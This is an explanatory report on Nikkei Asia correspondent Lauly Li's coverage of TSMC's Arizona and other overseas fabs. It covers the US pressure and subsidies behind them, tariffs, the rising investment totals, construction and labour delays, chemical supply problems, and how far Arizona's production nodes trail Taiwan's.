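# Lauly Li's Nikkei Asia reporting on TSMC's overseas fabs and US pressure

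## Lauly Li's beat, her sources and the basics of contract chipmaking

Lauly Li is a technology correspondent in Taipei for Nikkei Asia, the English-language publication of the Japanese media group Nikkei. Much of her reporting is about Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of chips that other companies design. TSMC long kept most of its production, and all of its most advanced production, in Taiwan. Since 2020 it has committed to building factories in Arizona, Kumamoto in Japan, and Dresden in Germany, as governments pressed or paid it to do so. Li and her colleagues have reported on these projects, often through the suppliers that build and equip the plants.

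### The beat and the partnership

Li has held her post since March 2018, according to *Lauly Li*, a short profile by the Hinrich Foundation. She covers the electronics supply chain, reporting on who makes the parts, where, and how the technology conflict between the United States and China is pushing companies to move. According to the National Press Foundation, an American journalism organisation, she was a finalist for the Society of Publishers in Asia's 2019 scoop award and received the society's 2020 awards for a scoop and for explanatory reporting.

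Li writes many of her stories with Cheng Ting-Fang, also known as Annie, who is Nikkei Asia's chief tech correspondent and covers hardware and chip supply chains (Hinrich Foundation, *Cheng Ting-Fang*). The two won a gold award in 2021 for a feature on the US campaign to cut China out of the technology supply chain (Nikkei Asia, 2021). They also shared the 2022 Hinrich award for trade reporting, and *Nikkei Asia captures international business reporting prize* (Peel) describes the three winning articles. In one, Cheng and Li traced the troubles of the iPhone 13 through the origins of its components. In another, written with Kim Jaewon, they showed that Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatened the supply of gases that chipmakers need. Ukraine controlled 70% of the world's neon supply, according to the National Press Foundation's account of the story. They published the article less than 36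 hours after the attack began, which depended on already knowing where obscure inputs came from.

Li was still writing for Nikkei Asia in October 2026. Her newsletter *No DRAM but plenty of good drama in Asia* (2026) shows how she works. She had been trying since early July to meet a longtime source at an electronics component maker. When they met in a Taipei café, he complained for more than 20 minutes about escorting Taiwanese clients to Japan, where they hoped to secure more parts. An executive at a company that supplies Nvidia servers had texted her during a public holiday to say that his colleagues were all at the factory. Li had meant to ask both men whether talk of a slowdown in AI development worried the supply chain. She wrote that she got her answer from their complaints about being busy.

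### How a typical story is built

On 19 March 2024 Cheng and Li reported that at least five suppliers to TSMC and Intel had delayed building in Arizona. The user Maximus (2024) reposted the text with its byline on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, as *TSMC, Intel suppliers delay U.S. plants on surging costs, labor crunch*. The reporters attributed the overall finding to "multiple chip industry executives briefed on the matter", but the evidence for each company's delay varies a good deal.

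| Supplier | What Cheng and Li reported | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| LCY Chemical | Slower construction, with chemicals coming by sea at first | Its chief executive, Vincent Liu, by name |
| Solvay | Construction on hold | Unnamed people, then a statement from the company |
| Topco Scientific | Logistics centre on hold | An unnamed Topco executive |
| Chang Chun Group | A much smaller plant than planned | An unnamed source on costs; the company declined to comment |
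| Kanto-PPC's joint venture | Sulphuric acid plant postponed | No source specific to the plant; Kanto-PPC declined to comment |

Two named consultants provided context. Lita Shon-Roy, who runs the materials consultancy Techcet, said that many suppliers feared finishing a factory before anyone needed it. Peter Hanbury of Bain pointed out that chemical makers earn thinner margins than chipmakers, so higher costs hurt them more. Chemical makers can also build their plants faster, so they can start later.

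This kind of sourcing works well for establishing that something has happened. Solvay's confirmation that work was on hold left little room for doubt. For Chang Chun and Kanto-PPC, the reader has to trust the reporters' judgement of sources whose jobs and distance from the decision are not disclosed, because a refusal to comment doesn't confirm a report.

The causes are harder to establish. Most of the suppliers blamed the price of labour and materials. The Topco executive said instead that local demand did not yet require so many local supplies, while Shon-Roy thought many companies were waiting for stronger demand or for money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that funds grants, loans and a tax credit for chip factories. Any of these causes would leave a lot empty, so an empty lot does not show which one was responsible. The suppliers also had an interest in stressing cost, because Washington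 had not yet settled the chipmakers' subsidies and would turn to materials companies only afterwards. Three unnamed executives said a plant in Arizona cost four or five times as much as one in Asia. Cheng and Li printed no breakdown of that figure, so it is better evidence of what people in the trade believed than of the actual ratio.

Plans also change after publication. Chang Chun's Arizona plant was entering trial production by November 2025, but that does not make the 2024 story wrong. Reports of what a company is considering call for even more caution. The Taipei Times (2021) relayed a Nikkei Asia report, based on three unnamed sources, that TSMC was considering a chip packaging plant in the United States. Such a report can be accurate when published even if the company never builds the plant.

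### Who wrote what

Many of the original articles are behind a paywall, and readers often encounter them second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and TSMC face chip fab construction delays and supplier woes* retold the March 2024 story and credited "Nikkei". The Taipei Times credited Nikkei Asia but no reporter. ChinaTechNews.com reposted Li's October 2026 newsletter under a staff byline, although the text opens with her greeting. Even Nikkei Asia's own pages can omit the reporters' names. The issue page for *The resilience myth* (2022), its cover story on chip supply chains, shows no byline, but Peel's account of the Hinrich award confirms that Cheng and Li wrote it.

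It is just as easy to give Li too much credit. *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*, a long Nikkei Asia feature from November 2025, is by Cheng, with additional reporting by Yifan Yu. It is safest to credit Nikkei Asia when no byline survives, and to credit both reporters for joint stories, since a shared byline does not show who found which source.

It isn't safe to infer Li's position on TSMC's expansion from her choice of stories, because she reports more than she argues. "The resilience myth" comes closest to a thesis under her name, and she shares that thesis with Cheng.

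### The vocabulary of chipmaking

A few companies, including Intel, both design and make chips, but most of the industry divides the work. "Fabless" firms design chips and own no factories, while foundries manufacture what others have designed, according to *Clash or Consensus*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University. TSMC credits its founder, Morris Chang, with pioneering the pure foundry business, and says its chips are in products from more than 500 companies. Because a pure foundry makes no chips of its own design, it does not compete with its customers, but it depends on them for business, and many of TSMC's largest customers are American.

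A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. Fabs can be large. *Chip titan TSMC caught in crossfire between US and China* (Cheng and Li, May 2020) describes a 42-hectare building site in the southern Taiwanese city of Tainan, where TSMC was preparing to make its next generation of chips. The materials must also be very pure. The silicon in a wafer has to be 99.9999999% pure, an executive at a materials distributor told Nikkei Asia for "The resilience myth", and the chemicals have to meet impurity limits in parts per trillion.

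Engineers call each generation of chipmaking technology a node and name it in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. A smaller number means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same area. Cheng and Li wrote in 2022 that the figure refers to the line width between transistors. On recent nodes, though, it works better as a name, because no feature of a "5-nm" chip has to measure 5 nm.

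The leading edge is the newest node, or nodes, in volume production at a given date, so it changes over time. When Cheng and Li visited Tainan, 5-nm production was about to begin there and 3-nm was to follow. Because a fab takes years to build, a company can announce a plant at the leading edge and open it a generation behind. Any promise to make "advanced" chips abroad should therefore specify a date.

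Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A leading-edge chip goes through more than 2,000 tightly coordinated process steps, according to Chiang in *TSMC Arizona yields depend on Taiwan's on-site experts*, and errors accumulate. Suppose each of 2,000 steps independently has a probability *p* of leaving a given chip intact. The yield is then *p* raised to the power of 2,000, which is about 82% if *p* is 99.99% but only about 14% if *p* is 99.9%. This simplifies how real defects occur, but it shows why a fab with the right machines can still lose money, and why engineers who have already tuned the same process elsewhere are so valuable.

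After the wafers are made, advanced packaging joins several chips, often with different functions, into one unit, sometimes by stacking them. Most AI processors need it, so a country with a leading-edge fab but no advanced packaging plant still has to send its wafers abroad to get usable AI processors.

Equipment move-in is when a company first installs production machines in a finished fab building, before production starts. It matters to reporters because many outside firms must know the date to deliver on time. In 2022 Taiwan News relayed a Nikkei report that move-in at TSMC's first Arizona fab would slip from about September to early 2023. Nikkei's sources added that TSMC had allowed a buffer, so mass production might not be delayed. TSMC usually needs about two years to set up a new plant in Asia.

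### Why TSMC stayed in Taiwan

Cost was one reason. Morris Chang said at an industry forum in 2021 that the United States could spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still have an incomplete supply chain, at a "much higher cost than what you currently have". Cheng and Li quoted his remarks the following year. Chang was not neutral, since he had built the company on the Taiwanese model. But complaints from the suppliers in Casa Grande, the Arizona town where all five had bought land, support his view, and those companies had been trying to make the American plan work.

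Costs depend partly on where suppliers are. Michigan Public (2025) reported that equipment makers and chip designers, including Applied Materials and Qualcomm, keep offices in the science park around TSMC's Taiwanese facilities. When a machine fails or a batch of chemicals goes wrong, the people who can fix it are close by. TSMC also has long relationships with its suppliers. Fu Tsu Construction, which was working on the Tainan site in 2020, had been its building partner since 1990. Joe Chou, president of the engineering firm Rayzher Industrial, told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that suppliers in overseas markets tended to be more fragmented. Chen (2026) reported that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, was still calling Taiwan's supply chain unmatched in June 2026.

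The cluster still depends on foreign suppliers. In June 2022 TSMC sent a team to Japan to ask why equipment makers could not deliver on time, and Cheng and Li traced the delays to valves, tubes and pumps of special plastic that only a handful of firms can make cleanly enough. Rotarex, a Luxembourg company, held close to 80% of the market for the ultra-pure valves on the industry's gas cylinders. Taiwan's advantage is that the people who put all this together are in one place.

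Those people are the third reason, and perhaps the hardest to move. Gordon (2023) reported in *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* that Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in July 2023 he might have to fly in engineers from Taiwan to help build in Arizona. Chiang found in January 2026 that yields there still depended on Taiwanese experts on site. A process with 2,000 steps involves a great deal of knowledge that nobody has fully written down, and each new fab in Taiwan could borrow staff from a neighbouring one.

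### Why the concentration worries governments

Concentrating production in Taiwan is efficient for TSMC but leaves its customers exposed. Taiwan produced 92% of the world's logic chips below 10 nm at the end of the 2010s, according to *Clash or Consensus*, and the rest came from elsewhere in Asia. That figure predates production in Arizona, but it shaped the policy debate. Taiwan has frequent earthquakes and lies roughly 100 miles from China, which claims the island as its territory. A war or a blockade could cut off supplies of the processors used in phones, data centres and weapons, and no other country could replace them quickly.

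Governments experienced a milder version of this in the chip shortage that began in late 2020. The US Department of Commerce estimated that shortages reduced American output by $240 billion in 2021, and carmakers worldwide built 7.7 million fewer cars than the year before. By mid-2022 governments had promised more than $100 billion to subsidise chip production at home.

Cheng and Li argued in "The resilience myth" that this money was going to the visible part of the supply chain. They interviewed more than two dozen senior executives over five months and relied on a Boston Consulting Group assessment that found at least 50 chokepoints, which are items with 65% or more of their supply in a single country or region. A new fab in Arizona or Kumamoto doesn't remove any of these chokepoints by itself. It may need special plastics made from fluorspar, a mineral that comes mostly from China. If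 every country builds fabs, the world may also end up with more capacity than it can use.

Some of the executives they quoted were less gloomy. Bertrand Loy, chief executive of the materials company Entegris, thought that an industry heading for $1 trillion in yearly sales could support some regional manufacturing, though not everywhere and not for every product. His view is closer to the article's than the headline suggests. Governments that want full self-sufficiency will almost certainly fail, but keeping some leading-edge chips flowing if Taiwan's fabs stop is a much smaller goal, and "The resilience myth" does not show that it is unachievable.

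TSMC has tried to stay out of the argument. "We don't know politics. That's between the governments," one of its executives told NPR in October 2025. But in January and March 2020, well before the shortage, Nikkei reported that Washington was pressing TSMC to make chips in the United States.

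## How US pressure led to the Arizona plants

In October 2019 the New York Times wrote about talks over Washington's desire for TSMC to make chips in America, according to Zafar in *TSMC Faced More Pressure To Relocate Production Inside U.S. Earlier This Month*, and Bloomberg followed in November. On 15 January 2020 the Nikkei Asian Review, as Nikkei Asia was then called, added detail about what American officials wanted, how they were asking for it and when they expected an answer.

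### The 2020 reports

In January, US officials were asking TSMC to make "military-use chips" in the United States, such as those in the F-35 fighter jet, and did not seem concerned about other chips, as Tom's Hardware noted at the time. Ian Steff, an assistant secretary of commerce, had visited three times, and on the third visit he met TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, and its founder, Morris Chang. Washington wanted TSMC to produce the chips on American soil or offer another secure arrangement before the presidential election that November. According to Strong (2020) in *Pentagon ups pressure on Taiwan's TSMC to produce chips in the U.S*, a senior Taiwanese official told Nikkei that the Americans did not plan to compromise. TSMC replied that it had never ruled out an American fab but had no concrete plan.

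By March, TSMC was considering a specific US plant, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *TSMC Weighs New U.S. Plant to Respond to Trump Pressure* (2020), which carries no byline. Two people briefed on the plan said the plant would make chips more advanced than the 5-nm ones due in that year's iPhones, and another source mentioned 2 nm. One person expected a site on the West Coast, which would be closer to customers.

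Cost was the obstacle to building in the United States. TSMC's newest 5-nm plant in Taiwan would cost more than $24 billion, including research and development. A person with knowledge of TSMC's thinking said it was "not possible" to match Taiwanese profits in the United States unless American customers and state governments paid part of the bill. TSMC's spokesperson, Nina Kao, said there was still no concrete plan and that "it all depends on customers' needs".

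Two months later, on 15 May 2020, TSMC announced a $12 billion plant in Arizona that would make 5-nm chips from 2024, at a rate of 20,000 wafers a month. Nikkei's sources were right that TSMC was seriously considering an American fab, but most of the details turned out differently. Arizona has no coast, and the node was 5 nm rather than something newer, so it would be four years old by the time the plant opened. The budget was about half the cost of the Taiwanese plant, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same things. The point about money held up better, since TSMC said it was proceeding on the understanding that the federal government and Arizona would support the project. The March article had warned that the proposal could change, so the differences don't show that anyone misinformed the reporters.

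The plant was also poorly matched to Washington's January request for military chips. According to the March article, the Xilinx chips in the F-35 used TSMC's 16-nm process, which a 5-nm fab would not run. The plant was best suited to making chips for phones and data centres.

American officials could also put pressure on TSMC through Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the Trump administration regarded as a security threat. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer and brought in more than 10% of its revenue, while TSMC relied heavily on American machines. Cheng and Li's May 2020 cover story, *Chip titan TSMC caught in crossfire between US and China*, was about TSMC's position between the two countries. On the day TSMC announced the Arizona plant, the US Commerce Department restricted the supply of chips made for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that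 September. If TSMC had hoped the plant would bring leniency, it did not get it. Building in Arizona did not require TSMC to give up much, because it was already preparing to make 3-nm chips at the Tainan site described in the cover story.

### Warnings, grants and loans

Washington first put pressure on TSMC through its customers. In 2019 the Pentagon warned several of them about the security risk of relying on a company in Taiwan, and they passed the warning on to TSMC, Nikkei Asian Review reported. One of Nikkei's January sources described an "urgent request from its U.S. customers under pressure from the American government". The warning did not make an American fab any cheaper, but TSMC could hardly ignore it, because American customers provided 60% of its $34.6 billion revenue in 2019.

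The CHIPS Act was meant to deal with that. The Commerce Department signed what Verdict described as a non-binding preliminary agreement with TSMC in April 2024 and made the award final that November. It offered up to $5 billion in loans and a grant of up to $6.6 billion. *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026), a Chinese-language report, gives the same figure for the grant. TSMC receives the grant in stages as it meets construction and production targets.

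The grant equals about 10% of the $65 billion that TSMC was then planning to invest, and only 2.5% of the $265 billion it plans now. The law's tax credit probably matters more. Congress set it at 25% of qualifying investment and raised it to 35% in 2025. At the higher rate, about $19 billion of qualifying spending yields a credit as large as the grant, and the credit grows with each new fab. It covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, which gave TSMC a good reason to break ground on several buildings that year.

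### Tariffs and the trade agreement

Donald Trump preferred threats to subsidies. Early in 2025 he said he would put tariffs on chips from Taiwan, and in March TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, joined him at the White House to announce another $100 billion for Arizona. Trump said the following month that he had given TSMC no money and had told it to build in America or pay a tax of up to 100%. That August, at an event with Apple's Tim Cook, he announced a tariff of about 100% on imported chips, with an exemption for companies building in the United States.

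In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, saying America should make half of the chips it needs at home, which he described as a 50-50 split with Taiwan. Taiwan's chief negotiator, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her team had never agreed to such a split and would not.

TSMC's plans may still bring it closer to Lutnick's target. About 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and newer will be in Arizona once it finishes the fabs announced so far, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). If American customers buy 60% of TSMC's total output of these chips, matching their share of its revenue in 2019, the Arizona fabs could fill half of their orders. If they buy 75%, which is closer to their recent share, the fabs could fill 40%. These estimates are rough because they leave out older chips and because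 American companies sell much of what they buy to users abroad.

The United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement in January 2026. It cut the general American tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15% and tied relief from chip tariffs to building fabs in the United States. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab there, it can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of chip tariffs. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company building a fab planned for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 wafers a month tariff-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. Planning a larger fab raises the allowance immediately, and starting another fab makes up for the drop when one is finished.

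The investment terms are easy to overstate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists $250 billion in direct investment by Taiwanese companies and $250 billion of "additional Taiwan investment", but in the terms published in January, the second sum was for credit guarantees. A guarantee helps a supplier borrow but does not oblige anyone to spend.

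### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC has raised its planned total four times.

| Date | Planned total | What TSMC added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab, at 5 nm |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | A second fab, at 3 nm; the first changed to 4 nm |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | A third fab, at 2 nm or newer |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
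| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four fabs, at 2 nm or newer |

These figures are for planned spending. TSMC announced its "intention" to invest in March 2025 (TSMC, 2025), and construction would continue past 2030 even under the $165 billion plan, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The last two increases total $200 billion, about three-quarters of the planned investment, and both came after Trump began threatening tariffs on chips.

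On 4 December 2026, Trump and TSMC gave different totals for the company's investment. At the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab, Wei said TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. When Lutnick said $265 billion in his speech, Trump leaned over and corrected him, 黃 reported. Wei had joked earlier that each meeting with Trump cost him another $100 billion.

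TSMC's release gave no exact figure, describing only a "multi-hundred-billion-dollar initiative", according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). When Reuters asked, the company said its official investment "remains US$265 billion" and that Wei had been referring to the $100 billion from July, according to *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official still stood by $365 billion.

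TSMC's figure is the one to use because TSMC is investing the money and the Commerce Department's July release had already counted the extra $100 billion in its $265 billion total.

TSMC may also build in Texas. In November 2026 its Arizona subsidiary applied for a tax break on a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County that would make chips at 2 nm or newer from 2031, according to *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026). The state estimates that TSMC would save $354.1 million in school taxes, but the company says it is still evaluating the investment, according to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026). *台積電德州設廠細節曝* (黃, 2026) reports that the application names more land in Arizona as the alternative. An applicant for a tax break has good reason to show that it could build elsewhere, so the filing is weak evidence that Texas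 will get the fab.

### Did customers decide?

TSMC's explanation has hardly changed since 2020. In January of that year, Liu said the company listened to its customers "as the priority". In July 2026, Wei said the latest $100 billion was "to support the strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers". The Commerce Department release that quotes him attributes the investment to the trade agreement. Both sides have an interest in their own explanation, because the administration wants credit for the factories and TSMC needs to assure shareholders that it is building them for commercial reasons.

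US pressure is the better explanation for the original plant. In January 2020, Liu was saying that costs in Taiwan were the lowest in the world, and two months before TSMC announced the American plant, it had no concrete plan to build one. Customers did ask for American production, but at least some of them were passing on a request from Washington. One of Nikkei's March sources said TSMC was going abroad because Taiwan was short of land, water and electricity. Those shortages are a good reason to build elsewhere, but they don't explain choosing a country where TSMC expected much higher costs.

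The AI boom has made the commercial case for the Arizona plants much stronger. In January 2026 Wei said TSMC had moved mass production at the second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged it to hurry, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The faster schedule suggests TSMC was not only trying to placate Washington, since it could have done that by announcing a large total and building slowly. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reported that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the Arizona fab in 2026 and that AMD plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors there at 2 nm. The first fab now contributes to TSMC's profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), although that does not mean it is as profitable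 as a fab in Taiwan.

TSMC needs many new fabs quickly because of AI demand, but that demand alone doesn't explain why so many of them are in Arizona, since a customer short of processors would be just as happy with ones from Tainan. Tariffs and security worries give customers a reason to care where their chips come from. So TSMC is following its customers, whose preferences Washington has influenced.

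### How far Arizona trails Taiwan

The fairest way to measure the gap is to compare when each node enters volume production in the two places.

| Arizona fab | Node | Start in Taiwan | Start in Arizona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | 2022 | Late 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| Second | 3 nm | Late 2022 | Second half of 2027 (target) | 4.5 to 5 years |
| Third | 2 nm | Late 2025 | By the end of the decade (target) | Up to 5 years |

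The 4-nm figure understates how far Arizona lags behind Taiwan, because 4 nm is an improved version of the 5-nm process that TSMC began using in Taiwan in 2020. Measured from 2020, the gap is more than four years. The 3-nm gap has grown because of construction delays. In December 2022, TSMC planned to start 3-nm production in Arizona in 2026 (TSMC 2022).

The third fab may start production earlier than its official target. Chen reported that TSMC would begin moving equipment into the second fab in the fourth quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. If the third fab then takes as long to reach production as TSMC has allowed for the second, it could start making 2-nm chips in the second half of 2028, about three years after Taiwan, though TSMC has not promised that.

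TSMC had begun preparing the site of its fourth Arizona fab by July 2026. It gave no production date for the fifth when it broke ground in December. It also started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. The company expects to make A14 chips, the generation after 2 nm, in Phoenix but has not said when.

Taiwan's government wants to preserve some of this gap. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their chips gives other countries a reason to protect the island. When TSMC started its third Arizona fab in spring 2025, the government was planning tighter controls on exports of advanced processes and on chip investment abroad, according to Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). Under the principle officials called "N-1", TSMC's overseas fabs must stay at least one generation behind the newest process in production in Taiwan. In November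 2025 officials described a stricter version, N-2, which would keep overseas fabs two generations behind.

The N-1 rule has not restricted production in Arizona so far. It would have allowed 3-nm production there from late 2025, when TSMC started 2-nm production in Taiwan, but the second fab won't be ready until about two years after that. The stricter N-2 rule would have stopped the first fab from starting 4-nm production in late 2024, because Taiwan's newest node was then 3 nm, only one generation ahead. Its effect on later fabs would depend on how officials count generations. For example, 2 nm could go abroad sooner if they counted A16, TSMC's process between 2 nm and A14, as a separate generation.

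Even the looser rule, N-1, could begin to matter with A14, which TSMC aims to start producing in 2028. The rule would keep A14 out of Arizona until the next generation was running in Taiwan, which would be in 2030 or 2031 if TSMC keeps to its recent pace of a new generation every two to three years. In July 2026 Raymond Greene, Washington's representative in Taipei, welcomed TSMC's pledge of an extra $100 billion as a sign of confidence in US-Taiwan relations, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026). Taiwan's Cabinet said at the same time that TSMC's most advanced technology would stay in Taiwan.

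## Why building in Arizona cost more and took longer

TSMC scheduled its first Arizona fab much as it would have in Taiwan. In Taiwan, equipment move-in usually comes about 15 months after construction starts, according to EIS's *TSMC Arizona plant delayed* (2022). Construction in Phoenix began in June 2021, and TSMC planned to move in equipment 15 months later, in September 2022. Any extra time for building in an unfamiliar country therefore had to come after move-in.

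TSMC had made a similar mistake with WaferTech, a fab in Washington state that it founded with three of its customers in 1996. Morris Chang later called his expectation that costs would be close to Taiwan's "extremely naive" (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*). WaferTech took four years to stabilize, and even then its profit margins on identical products were 20–25% below those in Taiwan.

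### Permits and missing rules

In February 2022, Nikkei Asia reported that equipment move-in would slip by three to six months. Its unnamed sources blamed a shortage of workers, Covid-19 and "complicated processes" for getting construction licences, as quoted in iMore's *iPhone 14 chipmaker TSMC is struggling to get its US plant built*. Staffing was the main problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's US Fab Faces Delays From Workforce Shortage and Covid*, and Intel was hiring for new fabs in the same state. The problems with permits and labour lasted for years.

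According to Cheng's November 2025 feature for Nikkei Asia, permits were slow partly because Phoenix had never hosted a plant like this one. Intel's fabs are less than an hour away, but in Chandler, a different jurisdiction. C.C. Wei said TSMC spent about $35 million on specialists to help it draft about 18,000 rules with local officials. Thomas Liu, a project manager at the Taiwanese builder United Integrated Services (UIS), expected the inspection of electricity transmission in one small area to take a day. It took three months, partly because the builders weren't sure what the officials were looking for.

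The 18,000 rules Wei described were ones that TSMC had helped to write because none existed. Later fabs on the campus can follow the same rules, so much of that work should not need repeating. But part of the gap will remain. Patel and colleagues estimate that permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where the government sets a maximum time for some approvals.

The delays probably cost far more than the specialists did. If TSMC had already spent half of its original $12 billion budget, and money tied up in an unfinished fab cost the company 8% a year, each month of delay would cost $40 million, more than the entire bill for specialists.

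Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told the annual shareholders' meeting in June 2022 that the plant would cost more than expected, as Construction Dive noted a year later. Contractors bore some of the extra cost. C.M. Lai, who runs UIS's American business, told Cheng that his company had underestimated operating costs, the wait for permits and the detail that American blueprints require. As a result, profits at UIS and Marketech, another Taiwanese builder, fell sharply for several years.

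### The dispute over workers

In June 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC and its suppliers were seeking visas to bring more than 500 workers from Taiwan. International Construction's *Taiwanese chip firm sends more workers to speed up construction* (2023) reported that TSMC confirmed on 29 June that it was sending more people temporarily, but said it had not decided how many. Three weeks later Liu told investors that Arizona had too few workers with the skills to install the machines, and that production would start in 2025 instead of 2024.

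The site already had more than 12,000 contract workers, according to The American Prospect, so 500 more would have added only about 4%. But these workers mattered more than their share of the workforce suggests. Installing a chipmaking machine means connecting it to lines for gas, chemicals, ultrapure water and power without contaminating any of them, and how quickly thousands of workers finish can depend on a few hundred who have done it before.

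The unions disputed that there was a shortage. The South China Morning Post's *US trade union fights TSMC plan to use Taiwanese workers* reported that one campaigned against the visas that August. Others accused TSMC of using a "skills shortage" as an excuse to hire cheaper foreign labour. Quartz reported that union representatives said that at least 50 electricians had decided to leave after learning of a cut to their incentive pay, and that TSMC later brought in 25 non-union workers from Taiwan. A former supervisor blamed the delays on disorganised management and on Taiwanese bosses who did not know American safety codes. Workers also told The American Prospect about life-threatening injuries.

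Both sides had an interest in their own account, since the unions wanted the jobs for their members and TSMC would rather blame the local labour market than its own management. The two explanations could both be true. Arizona had few people who had fitted out a leading-edge fab, because companies had built few there, and cutting the electricians' pay would have made that shortage worse.

In December 2023 TSMC and the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council reached an agreement on training, safety and local hiring, which still let TSMC bring in foreign specialists. But the following month Liu postponed production at the second fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, citing a shortage of skilled workers and trouble securing American government funding, according to Construction Dive (2023). TSMC was still negotiating its CHIPS Act award and had good reason to link the schedule to the funding,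 so it is hard to tell how much of the second delay was due to labour.

Labour was still a concern in 2025, when Wei told Donald Trump that a shortage of skilled workers would make it "very, very difficult" to complete the enlarged Arizona project in five years (Fortune, 2025). But contractors had become better at recruiting. By November 2025 UIS had 380 employees in Arizona, nearly all hired locally.

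### Chemicals and gases

A fab cleans each wafer many times, because residue from one step can ruin the next. Sulphuric acid and hydrogen peroxide strip off leftover material, and solvents help clean and dry the surface. Fabs constantly use large volumes of these liquids, which must be so pure that few companies can make them.

Several of those companies planned to follow TSMC to Arizona. In February 2021 LCY Chemical, which makes a cleaning agent for chip production, announced a plant there that would be its largest overseas investment, according to Fortune (2021). Solvay and Chang Chun were going to make hydrogen peroxide, and Kanto-PPC's joint venture would make sulphuric acid. Cheng and Li reported in March 2024, in an article Maximus reposted, that all four had delayed or scaled back their plans.

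Delays at the chipmakers and delays at their suppliers reinforced each other. Suppliers cited slow progress at TSMC and Intel as one reason for their own delays. Vincent Liu, LCY's chief executive, said a chemical plant needs scale to be efficient, which in practice requires a nearby fab that buys in bulk. But without local plants, the chipmakers have to pay for shipping and storage.

Peter Hanbury thought chemical makers could start building later than chipmakers, but an executive at the Japanese chemical company Daikin had told Nikkei Asia in 2022 that chemical plants take longer than fabs because they need extensive environmental assessments. Chang Chun's experience supports the executive's view. Calvin Su, who runs its Arizona business, had been on site for about four years when its plant entered trial production, and testing chemicals for use in chips can take another 12 months. Construction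 itself may be quick, as Hanbury said, but a supplier that waits until a fab is nearly ready will probably miss the fab's opening.

TSMC's first fab had been running for a year when LCY said it was ready to start building its plant, so the fab could operate with imported chemicals. Kuang Ming, the only supplier of sulphuric acid for TSMC's most advanced chips, has no plant in Arizona and stores its acid in the warehouses of another chemical maker, Sunlit. If shipping is interrupted, the fab could be left with only the acid in storage.

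Local supply can fail too. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it relies on the industrial gas company Linde. In 2025, an outage at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars, according to Patel and colleagues. A nearby supplier therefore does not help much if it has less experience serving leading-edge fabs than the people TSMC relies on in Taiwan.

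### How late the fabs were

| Milestone | Original target | Revised target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab, equipment move-in | September 2022 | February or March 2023 | Ceremony in December 2022 |
| First fab, volume production | 2024 | 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second fab, volume production | 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) |

TSMC celebrated the arrival of the first machines in December 2022, about three months after its original target and two or three months earlier than Nikkei's sources had expected. The sources may still have been right, because a ceremony needs only a few machines and most of the others could have arrived in 2023.

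Production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, earlier than the July 2023 forecast and within the year TSMC had named in 2020. But that target had allowed plenty of time. The fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, compared with TSMC's usual two or so in Asia. Taiwan News reported in 2022 that Nikkei's sources expected at least two and a half years in Arizona. These periods may not end at exactly the same stage, but that would not explain a difference of a year or more.

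The second fab will be a better test of whether TSMC has learned to build in Arizona. TSMC plans to move in equipment in the fourth quarter of 2026 and aims for production in the third quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). That leaves at most a year between move-in and production, compared with nearly two years at the first fab.

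There is some reason to be cautious about that target. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) reported that institutional investors in November 2025 expected TSMC to finish installing the second fab's equipment in the second quarter of 2026. But in late July, Chen reported that move-in was still to come. Either the investors had misunderstood the plan, or TSMC had used up some of the slack in its schedule.

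### Yields

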